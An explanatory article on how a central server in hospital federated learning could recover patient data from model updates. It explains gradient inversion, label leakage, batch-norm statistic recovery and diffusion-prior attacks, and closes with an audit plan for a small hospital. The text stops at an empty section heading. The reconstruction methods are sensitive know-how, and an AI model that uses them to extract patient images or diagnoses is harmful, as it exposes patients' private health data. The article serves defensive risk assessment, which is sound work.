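# Privacy risks of the central server in healthcare federated learning, and how to test and reduce them

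## How a hospital federation works and what its server receives

In federated learning, several organisations train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. In healthcare, these organisations are mostly hospitals. Each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own patients' records and sends the resulting model update to a central server, or aggregator. The server combines the updates into a new shared model and sends it back, and the cycle repeats, often for dozens or hundreds of rounds. Researchers call federated learning among a few institutions with large datasets "cross-silo" to distinguish it from federated learning across thousands of phones.

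Patient records stay at each hospital, but in every round the hospital sends out a model update computed from them. Someone with an update or the finished model can sometimes recover an image or a record from it, or establish that a particular person was among the patients. The central server collects every hospital's updates, so a federation's privacy depends heavily on who controls the server and what it receives.

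Hospitals join federations because few have enough data alone and they often can't pool it. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) lists cost, privacy and regulation among the reasons much of biomedicine has no large central dataset. The shortage is worse for rare diseases. Half of Europe's paediatric oncology centres each irradiate fewer than 25 children a year (Ding, Knoll and colleagues, 2026, *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*).

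*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of 160 articles as evidence that federated learning improves accuracy. In that review, decentralised models were more accurate than single-site models in 83% of comparisons. When the single-site model was not clinically useful, median gains ranged from 7.6 to 27 percentage points. Models trained on pooled data did better than decentralised models in 78% of comparisons on measures such as accuracy, but the median gap was only 0.7 to 1.5 points when both were good enough for clinical use. Garcia-Dias and colleagues, who built the open-source federated platform FLIP, think this loss is acceptable because law or contract often rules out pooling, and the practical alternative is a study at one hospital.

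### One round of federated averaging

As an example, five hospitals, A to E, train a chest X-ray classifier together. The classifier receives an X-ray and returns a probability for each of several findings, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The hospitals have 32,000 training images in total, but some have far more than others.

| Hospital | Training images | Weight in the average | Local steps per epoch (batch size 32) |
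|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20,000 | 0.625 | 625 |
| B | 8,000 | 0.250 | 250 |
| C | 3,000 | 0.094 | 94 |
| D | 800 | 0.025 | 25 |
| E | 200 | 0.006 | 7 |

The classifier is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A round begins when the server sends the current weights, w, to all five hospitals. At each hospital the training program draws a batch, here 32 X-rays, runs it through the network and compares the outputs with the radiologists' labels. The comparison yields a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are wrong. From the loss the program computes the gradient, which states for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew a little:

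g = (1/32) · Σᵢ ∇ℓ(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the 32 images xᵢ and their labels yᵢ. The program then completes one local step by moving every weight a short distance against its gradient, w ← w − η·g, where the learning rate η sets the distance. An epoch is one full pass through a hospital's training images, which takes 625 steps at hospital A and seven at hospital E, where the last step uses only eight images.

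Hospitals usually take many training steps before they report to the server. Ding et al. and Garcia-Dias et al. both chose five epochs per round, which would mean 3,125 steps at hospital A and 35 at hospital E in the five-hospital example.

A hospital sends back either the gradient from a single step or the change in the weights after all its local steps, Δ = w(new) − w(received). Some software sends the new weights instead, which is equivalent because the server can subtract the weights it sent out. The number of steps matters a good deal for privacy. A gradient from one step is a direct average over 32 images, computed at weights the server has. A weight change after 35 steps combines 35 such averages, and all but the first are computed at intermediate weights that never leave the hospital.

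The server then combines the five updates. The standard rule is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which weights each hospital by its share of the records:

w(next) = w + Σₖ pₖ·Δₖ, with pₖ = nₖ / 32,000

Here nₖ is the number of training images at hospital k. Suppose one of the network's weights is 0.500 when the round begins. After local training, it is 0.520 at A, 0.510 at B, 0.480 at C, 0.540 at D and 0.700 at E. The weighted sum of the changes is about +0.015, so the new shared value is 0.515. Hospital E moved this weight ten times as far as A, but E's change adds only about 0.001 to the result.

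Another hospital that receives only the new shared model therefore learns very little about E. The server, however, received E's full change of +0.200 before averaging, so E's small share of the average does not protect it from the server. E's patients are, if anything, more exposed than A's, because each of E's 200 images makes up a hundred times as large a share of its hospital's update as each of A's 20,000 images.

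### What reaches the server

In a plain FedAvg federation, with no added protection, the server can see all of the following:

- Each hospital's update, separately, in every round. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum, would remove this item.
- Batch normalization statistics, if the network has them. Many image classifiers contain layers that rescale the network's internal signals, and these layers keep running means and variances of those signals. The values come from the hospital's own images, and software that transmits the whole model transmits them too.
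- The number of records at each hospital, which FedAvg needs for its weights.
- The training settings, such as batch size, learning rate and number of epochs. The server often issues them itself.
- Evaluation scores from each hospital.
- A record of which hospitals took part in each round.
- Every version of the shared model, including the final one.

Several working systems send more than this. In FLIP, each site sends weight updates, patient counts for the cohort, numerical scores from each round, and execution logs. The logs deserve a closer look than they usually get, because their content depends on what the researcher's code prints. FLIP's central hub also keeps the database query that selected the patients. Anyone who reads that query knows what all the patients in the training data have in common, so learning that someone is in the data can reveal their diagnosis.

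The server can also measure how long each site takes to complete a round. In FLIP's trial run between Britain and Thailand, the server recorded a turnaround of about 130 seconds per round at the British site and 738 seconds at the Thai one. Both sites trained on roughly 1,900 images, so the gap mostly reflects different graphics processors. An operator who knew each site's hardware could still use these times to estimate the size of a dataset that a hospital preferred not to disclose.

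Some federations exchange summary statistics before training starts. Ding and colleagues trained a model to outline organs on children's CT scans. Each hospital first sent the server a "fingerprint" of its dataset, which the server used to choose a common network design. They note that a federation can skip this exchange, for instance by designing the network around the largest hospital's data alone.

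Other platforms restrict such statistics. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026) reports that each FL-Net site applies privacy measures to its patient counts before sending them to the central platform, and that the platform receives training results only if the site has agreed to publish them there. TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research* reports that the platform of the Cancer AI Alliance, a group of American cancer centres, does not return answers that cover fewer than five patients. Such thresholds suit counts and tables, but they do not protect model updates, which are not patient counts.

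Federations also have reason to send the server more information, because a shared model may work well at a city teaching hospital and badly at a rural clinic. To detect such differences, *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that federations require validation scores from each site and participation data for every round. This is sensible quality control, but it also gives the server an ongoing description of each hospital.

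An update can be much smaller than the full model. In the British–Thai run, the sites trained only the network's last layer, for five findings, and left the rest frozen. A filter dropped the smallest tenth of the weight changes and capped the others at 0.01. Each update was tens of kilobytes. An assessment of a federation has to start from what its software actually transmits, which the name of the algorithm does not determine.

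### Who operates the servers

According to Ding and colleagues, only 5.2% of published studies of federated learning in healthcare are real-world implementations. Their own study is one of these, and it is unusually clear about where the server was. The two participants were in Utrecht and Heidelberg, with 171 and 49 CT scans in their training sets. The server ran inside the network of University Medical Center Utrecht, so one participant hosted the machine that received the other's updates. Firewalls blocked a direct connection, so Heidelberg uploaded its weights to SURFdrive, a cloud storage service, and a program in Utrecht fetched them from there. Someone might therefore read an update on the storage service as well as on the server, although a diagram of a hospital federation would seldom show the storage service.

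FLIP's British–Thai federation hosted its server on Amazon Web Services, a commercial cloud provider, while each site ran its own node. The run used only synthetic X-rays, so no patient was at risk, but it provides little evidence of how the parties would have divided responsibility for real records.

The Cancer AI Alliance uses real, de-identified records. Its members are Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Johns Hopkins, which together cover more than a million patients, according to Dana-Farber. Eight pilot projects were under way in March 2026. Each centre sends back "model weights and measures", which are merged in a central location (Fred Hutch, 2026). Fred Hutch is the coordinating centre, according to TechTarget, and the alliance's backers include Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. None of these three sources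 identifies who hosts the central component, which a hospital would want confirmed in writing before joining.

Germany's RACOON network is a national imaging federation that links the radiology departments of all 38 German university hospitals. *Current State of Community-Driven Radiological AI Deployment in Medical Imaging* (2022) describes its central services, which run in a secure cloud environment called RACOON-CENTRAL. A site can have the software installed without taking part in live training. Garcia-Dias and colleagues point out that RACOON's published federated training ran at six of the 38 sites, on 582 lung scans.

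### What could go wrong for patients and hospitals

The most serious harm is reconstruction, in which someone uses an update to recover a training record, such as a patient's X-ray. The usual technique is gradient inversion, which searches for inputs that would have produced the update the server received.

Membership inference is an attack that tests whether a given person's record was in the training data. It does not recover the record, and the attacker must already have that record or something close to it. The harm depends on whose records were used for training. If the five hospitals train on everyone who had a chest X-ray, the attacker learns that a person once had an X-ray at one of them. But if hospital E is a tuberculosis clinic and all 200 of its images come from patients under treatment, membership at E reveals the disease.

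A third kind of inference concerns groups and institutions. An update may reveal what share of a hospital's patients have a certain condition, or which scanner it uses, without exposing any individual. Hospitals sometimes disclose such properties on purpose. Heidelberg's dataset included 32 scans of children lying on their left side, while all the children in Utrecht's dataset lay on their back, and the two teams shared information about patient position and used it to set up the training. Sharing that detail is harmless, but revealing the share of patients with HIV or a high rate of complications could harm the community concerned or the hospital's reputation.

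These harms require different kinds of access. *In the Pursuit of Privacy* (Topaloglu, Morrell and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes inference during training, which uses the parameters that hospitals send, from inference over the output, which requires only the ability to query the finished model. Membership inference can work in the second way, so it remains possible for anyone who can use the model, long after the server has been switched off. *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*, the Digital Health & Discovery Platform's October 2026 account of a Canadian federation, acknowledges that even aggregate metadata or trained models "can potentially reveal sensitive information", so the federation's architecture alone cannot guarantee privacy.

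### Four kinds of adversary

Security researchers classify adversaries by what they are able and willing to do. They use "the server" to mean whoever controls the machine, whether a company, a hospital's IT department or a single administrator.

An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol exactly, sending out the correct model and computing the correct average, but it also keeps copies of the updates and analyses them. It can attempt every harm described above, with as much time and computing power as its operator chooses to use, and it can compare a hospital's updates across all the rounds. It cannot make the updates more revealing than normal training does.

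A malicious server can interfere with training. It may alter the model it sends so that the returning update exposes individual images more clearly, or send one hospital a different model from the rest. It may change the training settings, for example to a single step on a single image. It may also invite only hospital E to a round, so that the "average" is just E's update. Such interference is easier to detect than passive copying because the altered model or unusual instruction has to reach the hospital, where someone can inspect it.

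Some malicious servers could get patient data without using the updates. Garcia-Dias and colleagues cite an August 2026 security advisory about the federated client of MONAI, a widely used toolkit for medical imaging. The client loads whatever code its configuration names, without checking it against a list of permitted code, so a compromised aggregation server can run programs on the hospital's machine. Such a program could read the X-rays directly. This is an ordinary software security flaw, so mathematical protections applied to the updates would not fix it.

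An outsider who breaks into the server and gains read access resembles the honest-but-curious operator, limited to whatever the server has stored. An intruder with full control can do anything a malicious operator can. If the server archives every update, the intruder can see the whole history of the training, but if it deletes each update after averaging, the intruder can see only the rounds still to come.

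In the remaining case, the server colludes with one of the hospitals. The hospital gives the server its own update, its patients' records, and a good idea of what chest X-rays in the region look like. The records help with membership inference, since a patient of hospital A may also have visited B. The update weakens the protection from secure aggregation. If the server sees only the weighted sum of five updates and A reveals its own, the server can subtract it to get the sum for B, C, D and E, and B supplies two thirds of the images behind that sum. Each additional colluding hospital lets the server subtract another update.

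With only two hospitals, secure aggregation does not hide their updates from each other, because either one can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. It would therefore not have hidden Heidelberg's updates from a server in Utrecht's network. This is not evidence of how Utrecht behaved.

### What is on record about attacks

To show what is possible, researchers carried out the reconstructions and membership tests that Topaloglu and colleagues describe. Serious flaws have also been publicly reported in the software that real federations run. Both FLIP and the Utrecht–Heidelberg federation used NVIDIA's FLARE. In April 2026 NVIDIA fixed three such flaws in FLARE with version 2.7.2, according to the copy of its notice in Vulners' *Security Bulletin* (2026). One was in the dashboard that administrators use to manage users. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24178* (2026), an entry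 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, an attacker without a login could bypass the dashboard's authorization checks, and the possible results include leaked information and code execution. Another flaw let an attacker with low-level access send a malicious message that might run code on the receiving machine.

Ding and colleagues report using version 2.5.2, which is in the affected range. This does not mean that anyone could have reached their server from outside, or that anyone did.

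Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-24186* (2026) relays an assessment by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, that lists no known exploitation of the malicious-message flaw. The assessment covers only that flaw in one product, so it cannot show whether anyone has attacked a working hospital federation by another route. Even a complete incident register would be weak evidence about an honest-but-curious server. An operator who copies the updates that hospitals send during normal training triggers no alarm and changes nothing the hospitals could observe, so there would be no incident to report.

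## Testing whether a server that follows the protocol could reconstruct patient images

An honest-but-curious server can attempt gradient inversion on any update it receives. The attack can recover an image almost exactly or produce only noise. Much of the difference comes from how many images and training steps went into the update, though the network's design also matters. Researchers disagree about how vulnerable a realistic hospital federation is to this attack.

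### The exact leak in one neuron

A linear neuron multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the products and a bias. With two inputs, its output is z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Suppose the inputs are the two pixels of a patient's image, with brightness 0.8 and 0.2, and the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit that z rises. Raising w₁ a little raises z by 0.8 times as much, so the gradient for w₁ is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Likewise, the gradient for w₂ is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The bias is added to z directly, so its gradient is 0.50. Anyone who receives these three gradients can recover the image by dividing each weight's gradient by the bias's gradient, which gives 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8 and 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.2.

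Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, give the general form:

x = (∂ℓ/∂w) / (∂ℓ/∂b)

The identity holds whenever the bias gradient is not zero. In many networks, a function called ReLU replaces the neuron's negative outputs with zero, so an image that produces a negative output contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient.

If the batch also includes a second patient, with pixels 0.4 and 0.6 and a loss that rises by 0.3 per unit of z, the hospital sends averages of (0.40 + 0.12) / 2 = 0.26 for w₁, (0.10 + 0.18) / 2 = 0.14 for w₂ and (0.5 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.40 for the bias. Dividing the first two averages by the third gives 0.65 and 0.35, a blend of 62.5% of the first patient's image and 37.5% of the second's. The server has no direct way to tell this blend from a real image. With larger batches, the blend includes more patients.

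But batching protects less than this example suggests. If only one of 32 patients activates a neuron, the division returns that patient's input exactly. A layer also has many neurons, each with a different blend of the same patients' inputs, so an attacker can try to separate them. Diana and colleagues cite attacks by honest-but-curious servers that extend exact recovery to batches of up to 200 records, provided the batch has fewer records than each record has input values. An X-ray of 224 × 224 pixels has 50,176 values, so a batch of 200 meets this condition.

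However, image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every input. They usually begin with convolutions, small filters that slide across the image, and the division does not work there. But most end with a fully connected layer, so the input to that layer can be computed from its gradients, as Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020) point out in *Inverting Gradients*. That input is a list of features extracted by the network, which already carry some information about the image.

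The last layer's gradients also leak the diagnosis. Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020), in *iDLG*, showed that gradients reveal the true label when a network trains with the usual cross-entropy loss on single-choice labels. In both that network and a classifier that gives a separate probability for each finding, the bias gradient of each output is the predicted probability minus the label. If the network gives pneumonia a probability of 0.30, the gradient is 0.30 − 1 = −0.70 when the radiologist recorded pneumonia and +0.30 when they did not. For a single image and a single training step, the sign alone reveals each finding. For a batch, the server can still use the average gradient to estimate how many patients had pneumonia. An audit that looks only for recognisable images can therefore miss leaked diagnoses.

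### Searching for an image that fits the gradient

Where division fails, an attacker can search. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, minimised the squared distance between the observed gradient g and the gradient of a made-up image x′ with a made-up label y′:

min over x′, y′ of ‖∇ℓ(w; x′, y′) − g‖²

The search begins with random noise. The attacker runs the noise through the network, computes the gradient it would have produced, and changes the pixels to bring this gradient closer to g. Unlike in normal training, the weights stay fixed. Zhu and colleagues recovered near-perfect copies of small pictures, including faces, within 1,200 iterations. They made the task easier by using untrained networks with random weights and replacing ReLU with a smoother function. Batches slowed the search because the order of the images doesn't affect the gradient, so many arrangements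 fit equally well.

Geiping and colleagues changed the objective to one that also worked on trained networks and larger photographs:

min over x′ of 1 − cos(∇ℓ(w; x′, y), g) + α·TV(x′)

The cosine compares only the directions of the two gradients. A gradient's direction carries more information about the image than its length, which mostly reflects how well the network already fits the image. TV stands for total variation, the sum of brightness differences between neighbouring pixels. This term favours smooth pictures over speckled ones, and α sets its weight.

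They used this objective to recover recognisable photographs from trained networks of 18 and 152 layers, and several images from an average over 100 images. Success depended heavily on the picture. Two photographs of tench, a freshwater fish, leaked clearly, while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing. An audit that tries only one X-ray can therefore overstate or understate the risk.

Both objectives need a gradient computed at weights the server has. After one local step, the server can get it by dividing the weight change by the learning rate and reversing the sign. After 35 steps, it has only a sum of gradients, nearly all computed at weights it never saw. An attacker can simulate all the local training on candidate images, but the computation grows with the number of steps. A method that needs less computation looks for a single set of weights, between the starting and final weights,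 whose gradient approximates the whole sum. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025; last revised November 2026) extends the search beyond the straight line between the starting and final weights, and averages the gradients at two points instead of one. On CIFAR-100, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs, this improved reconstructions by 4.65 decibels over the single-point method, which means the squared pixel error fell by about two thirds. The attacker in these tests had the correct labels, and the clients' normalization layers ran in a mode that favours the attack. Still, the result means that a hospital should not assume multiple local steps will keep protecting its images as attacks improve.

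### How batch normalization both hinders and helps

Batch normalization layers rescale each internal signal, or channel, using a mean and a standard deviation. In training mode they compute these from the current batch, and in evaluation mode they use the stored running values, which the server has.

In training mode, batch normalization makes the gradient depend on batch statistics that the attacker has to guess. If the attacker's simulation uses the model's stored statistics instead, even the patient's true X-ray produces the wrong gradient, and the search moves away from it. Many early attacks avoided this problem by relying on evaluation mode, which few hospitals would choose for training.

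The same layers can help the attacker, because the running values usually travel with the update. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, show how to undo the averaging. With the common momentum setting of 0.1, the layer updates its running mean as follows:

new = 0.9 × old + 0.1 × batch, so batch = 10 × new − 9 × old

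Suppose the server sent out a running mean of 0.50 for one channel and received 0.53 back. The hospital's batch mean was then 10 × 0.53 − 9 × 0.50 = 0.80. The server can recover the variance the same way, with a small correction for the number of values averaged. ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, has 4,800 such channels, so one step exposes 9,600 exact statistics about the batch. The attacker then favours candidate images that reproduce these statistics.

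The recovery is exact only when the hospital takes one local step. After two steps, the running mean is 81% the old value, 9% the first batch and 10% the second, and the server can't separate the two batches. After hospital E's 35 steps, the old value makes up 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, of the running mean. The rest comes from E's own patients, but it describes them as a group.

Keeping these statistics at the hospital is not a dependable defence. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* that their attack failed without them. But Valadi and colleagues replaced the missing values with statistics from other images and, on one small network, still did better than the standard attack that has the real running values. They chose the substitute images by how well the attack worked, so their result reflects a strong attacker.

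### The chest X-ray test

Hatamizadeh and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the test closest to the five-hospital example. They trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish normal chest X-rays from those of patients with COVID-19. Eight simulated clients had 8, 32, 128 or 512 images each, in batches of four or eight, and a ninth had a single image. Every client trained in training mode for one epoch in each of 100 rounds.

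The attacker was an honest-but-curious server that had the current weights, the training configuration, each client's separate update and the batch normalization statistics. The search started from an average chest X-ray computed from a different public dataset. The attack failed without the current weights.

Only the client with one image was at high risk. Its update came from one step on one X-ray, and the attack reconstructed a recognisable version of it. The attack began its search from an average X-ray, and for the other eight clients, the reconstructions generally resembled the training images less than that starting image did. One of those clients also took only one step, but on a batch of eight images, and combining eight patients in one update was enough to defeat this attack.

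To separate the effects of batch size and local steps, the team started with one X-ray and added others, either by enlarging the batch while keeping a single step or by adding steps while keeping a batch size of one. The reconstructions became less similar to the original X-ray in both cases. Adding steps degraded them especially, because each step made the attacker's estimate of the batch statistics less accurate.

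Attacks late in training produced more realistic images than early ones. By round 90, the images reconstructed for larger clients had begun to resemble real chest X-rays, but the team could not match any of them to the training data. The search was drawing on what the network had learned about how chest X-rays look in general.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably exaggerated the risk. Their results support this conclusion for the attack they built, but they tested only one network design and did not try attackers who use image-generating models.

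### Evidence that modern networks resist

Valadi and colleagues, several of whom work at the Swedish federated-learning company Scaleout Systems, go further, calling reconstruction "improbable in modern, performance-optimized configurations, even at batch size one" in a 2026 revision of their paper. They let the attacker work from an update computed on one image in one local training step, and supplied the correct labels. They chose a target image that had proved easy to attack and ran 30 attempts per network on full-size photographs.

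Four of the five modern classifiers yielded noise or faint traces of colour. The fifth, Swin-T, is a vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and learns how they relate. It leaked coarse shapes and colours, but reconstruction failed when the batch contained a second image.

A failed attack is ambiguous, since the gradient may lack the information or the search may have got stuck. To distinguish these cases, Valadi and colleagues devised a feasibility probe. It follows a straight line from random noise x₀ to the true image x*:

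x(α) = (1 − α)·x₀ + α·x*, with α running from 0 to 1

At points along the line, the probe compares a step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length, measuring how much each improves the gradient match. The score, ν, is the share of comparisons in which a random step does better. A ν near 0 means that the gradient points towards the patient's image, and a ν near 1 means that it gives a search starting from noise no guidance. The probe takes about 4,000 passes through the network, while one attack takes roughly 10,000 iterations, each requiring more computation than a pass. Because the probe requires the true image, it can be run by a hospital but not by a server.

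In training mode, three object detectors scored 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88, and attacks on all three failed. In evaluation mode, the score of one of them, YOLOv8-nano, dropped from 0.97 to 0.00, and the attack then recovered faint but visible structure. A low score does not prove that an attack will work, because the classifiers ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T scored 0.09 and 0.01 on small photographs and attacks on both still failed.

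At 224 × 224 pixels, a common image size for X-ray classifiers, the probe gave every network a score of 0, including those that resisted reconstruction, because the random steps were too weak a comparison at that size. Until someone fixes this, the probe can't show that a chest X-ray model resists reconstruction.

"Modern" also covers fewer networks than it may seem to. An ordinary ResNet-18, which normalizes signals after each convolution, resisted reconstruction in training mode. A variant that normalizes before each convolution leaked recognisable structure, even with 16 small photographs in the batch. DenseNet, a popular choice for chest X-rays, also normalizes before each convolution. Valadi and colleagues did not test DenseNet, but they warn that common medical-imaging setups, with small networks and low resolution, resemble the ones they found vulnerable and fall outside their conclusions.

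### Attackers who have a model of X-rays

Valadi and colleagues also exclude learned image priors. A prior is whatever the attacker assumes about the image before seeing the gradient. Total variation is a weak prior because it assumes only smoothness, while a generative model trained on thousands of public X-rays is a much stronger one. They argue that a server in a privacy-sensitive federation may not have such knowledge of the clients' data. Their argument is hard to accept for chest X-rays, because large public collections exist and Hatamizadeh and colleagues used one.

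*GradInvDiff* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture by gradually removing noise, to attack medical images. At each stage, the diffusion model produces a cleaner image. The attack adjusts this image in five small steps so that its gradient better matches the hospital's, then blends the adjusted and unadjusted versions. The gradient has the most influence early, when the outline forms, and the diffusion model has the most influence late, when the fine detail appears.

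Wang and colleagues tested X-rays, liver CT slices and blood-cell images on ResNet-18 and a smaller network, and beat earlier attacks on most measures. Their evidence on batches is more limited, because they tried batches of four and eight only on blood-cell images of 64 × 64 pixels. On ResNet-18, structural similarity fell from 0.578 for one image to 0.499 for four and 0.390 for eight, which they call stable. They do not report whether batch normalization ran in training mode, which could determine the outcome, according to Valadi and colleagues' results. In the published reviews, one referee noted that both networks are very small. Wang and colleagues replied that they had kept all target images out of the diffusion model's training data, so it could not simply reproduce images it had already seen.

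Fine-tuning offers less protection than the small size of its updates suggests. In *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (November 2026), Badiya, Manna and colleagues attacked vision transformers that clients had adapted with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. From these updates alone, the attacker could not be sure where each image patch belonged, and quite different jumbled pictures fitted the same gradient. The researchers then had the server specify an architecture with extra trainable position markers in each layer. With four small photographs per batch, the structural similarity between the reconstructions and the originals rose from 0.126 to 0.628. When clients held 16 images and took several steps, it reached only about 0.22.

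The study calls this server honest-but-curious because the server announces its design and follows it. The term fits only loosely, since the added markers make leakage worse, and a hospital should ask why a proposed architecture includes them. The study used photographs of objects, faces and cars, so its figures do not apply to X-rays.

Averaging over a large batch can also fail to prevent reconstruction. In *GUIDE*, Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025) reconstructed photographs from a gradient averaged over 256 images. They built on an earlier attack that separates the blends of images from many neurons into individual images, and trained a diffusion model to clean up that attack's typical errors. Their target, VGG-16, is an older network with very large fully connected layers, which supply thousands of blends. A ResNet that outputs five findings has only five neurons in its one fully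 connected layer, too few to separate 32 patients in this way. Valadi and colleagues group the underlying attack with those that need a malicious server. That seems wrong for VGG-16, because the large layers are part of its standard design and the server doesn't need to alter the model.

| Test | Images and network | Behind the update | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Chest X-rays, ResNet-18 | 1 image, 1 step | Recognisable X-ray |
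| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | Chest X-rays, ResNet-18 | 8 to 512 images, 1 epoch | No identifiable patient |
| Valadi and colleagues | Large photographs, five modern classifiers | 1 image, 1 step | One partial leak |
| Valadi and colleagues | Small photographs, ResNet-18 variant | 16 images, 1 step | Recognisable structure |
| Wang and colleagues | Blood cells, ResNet-18, diffusion prior | 8 images, 1 step | Degraded, similarity 0.390 |
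| Carletti and colleagues | Large photographs, VGG-16, diffusion clean-up | 256 images, 1 step | Closer likeness than the attack without clean-up |

Differences in test conditions explain much of the disagreement between these studies. The positive results come from single images, small images, older network designs or strong priors. None of the studies tested the combination that would matter most to a hospital, an attack using a diffusion prior on X-rays in batches of 32, after dozens of steps in training mode. The evidence suggests that such an attack is unlikely to succeed.

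### The patient or a typical X-ray

Chest X-rays all show ribs, a heart shadow and two dark lungs, so a generative model can produce a convincing one without using any gradient. When an attack returns a sharp X-ray, the auditor has to check whether it shows the patient whose X-ray produced the gradient.

Most studies answer with similarity scores. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the average squared pixel error into decibels. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local brightness, contrast and texture, and gives 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them, and lower values mean a closer match. On the chest X-rays that Wang and colleagues attacked through ResNet-18, the scores disagree about which attack did best:

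| Attack | PSNR (higher is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) | LPIPS (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine matching, from Geiping and colleagues | 15.7 | 0.264 | 0.797 |
| GGDM, an earlier diffusion attack | 16.8 | 0.487 | 0.589 |
| GradInvDiff | 16.4 | 0.471 | 0.249 |

GradInvDiff has clearly the best LPIPS score but does slightly worse than GGDM on the other two metrics. A PSNR of 16.4 means that pixels are off by about 15% of the full brightness range. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to a known trade-off between visual realism and pixel accuracy. That explanation complicates the privacy assessment, because a diffusion model can produce realistic images without information from the patient's data.

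Other comparisons found similar problems. In Carletti and colleagues' test with 256 images, cleaning up the reconstructions improved PSNR from 12.35 to 14.78, barely changed SSIM and made LPIPS worse. DreamSim, a newer score fitted to human judgements, improved from 0.60 to 0.44 (lower is closer), which matched the researchers' own visual inspection. *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images* (2023) tested such scores more directly by asking several people whether they could recognise each reconstruction, across five datasets and four attacks. PSNR and SSIM correlated only weakly with the answers and often contradicted each other. The paper's own score, SemSim, which learns from human annotations, did much better, though recognising the subject of a photograph is easier than telling two patients' lungs apart.

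An SSIM value means little without a baseline. Hatamizadeh and colleagues found that the average X-ray, which contains nothing specific to the patient, already scored 0.37 against the one-image client's X-ray. They therefore measure leakage relative to that starting point:

relative leakage = (SSIM of reconstruction − SSIM of prior) / SSIM of prior

A reconstruction that scored 0.30 would get (0.30 − 0.37) / 0.37 = −0.19, so the attacker would have done better to keep the average X-ray. Even a positive value does not prove that a reconstruction identifies a patient, because some of their reconstructions beat the baseline but showed nothing identifying on inspection. They also note that a picture with an SSIM of about 0.5 can still be unrecognisable. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline for X-rays, so it is unclear how much of their 0.471 came from the gradient.

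A better test is whether the reconstruction can be matched to the right patient among many. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used features from a general-purpose image network to find the nearest match to each reconstruction among all the clients' training and validation images. They counted a success if the nearest image came from the attacked client, and the client with one image scored a perfect 1.0. This criterion would be too generous for a large hospital. Hospital A holds 62.5% of the images in the five-hospital example, so a generic X-ray would often match one of A's by chance. The test should count only matches to the exact patient.

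A control run can show what the prior contributed. The auditor repeats the attack with the gradient from a different patient who has the same diagnosis. If the result resembles the original target just as much, the likeness came from the prior. A radiologist should also look for details that a typical X-ray lacks, such as a pacemaker, a healed fracture or a name printed in the corner.

### An audit of the 200-image hospital

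Hospital E should run the audit itself, on its own machines, because the scoring requires the true images. The steps below start with the checks that take the least work, then move from the attacker's best case to the real settings.

1. Capture a real update on its way out of the hospital. Check whether it carries one step or 35, whether batch normalization statistics travel with it, and which mode those layers use. If the federation ever switched to one step per round, some of E's updates would cover only the eight images in its last batch, so E should drop that batch or merge it with another.
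2. Try everything that needs only arithmetic. Read the labels from the last layer, apply the division to any fully connected layer, and undo the running averages. If E is the tuberculosis clinic, a correct diagnosis is already a reportable leak.
3. Confirm that the attack software works by running it on a network known to leak, such as the ResNet-18 variant that normalizes before each convolution. Without this check, a failed attack may only reflect a bug.
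4. Attack the federation's actual network under the easiest conditions: one image, one step and known labels. Use the current weights from an early, a middle and a late round. Start once from noise and once from an average X-ray, then add a diffusion model trained on public X-rays that include none of E's patients.
5. Move towards the real settings, with batches of eight and 32, then seven steps and finally 35. Include a method built for multi-step updates. Let the attacker combine rounds as well, because the same 200 patients contribute to every round that E joins, and Diana and colleagues cite an attack that pools information in this way.
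6. Score each result against the starting image, the control run and a pool of other patients' X-rays, then show the closest matches to a radiologist.

E has few enough images to test them all, but Hospital A, with 20,000, would have to test a sample. If A tested 200 random images and identified none, the usual 95% confidence limit would still allow for up to about 1.5% of its images, or 300, being recoverable.

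Published evidence suggests that a leak in E's one-image test is plausible, especially with a strong prior or a DenseNet. At 35 steps, the closest comparisons are Hatamizadeh and colleagues' clients with 128 and 512 images, which took 16 and 64 steps per round in batches of eight. Neither leaked an identifiable X-ray. E's larger batches should make reconstruction harder still, but the newer priors and multi-step methods leave more doubt about whether images could leak than those results alone would.

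If E's audit finds leakage only for single images, E can reasonably send its normal 35-step updates, as far as image reconstruction is concerned. If E can identify even one patient from the audit at the real settings, it should stop sending updates that the server can read individually. In either case, E's software should refuse any batch size or number of steps below the values that passed, because the server could lower them in a later round.

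## Checking for a model altered by the server

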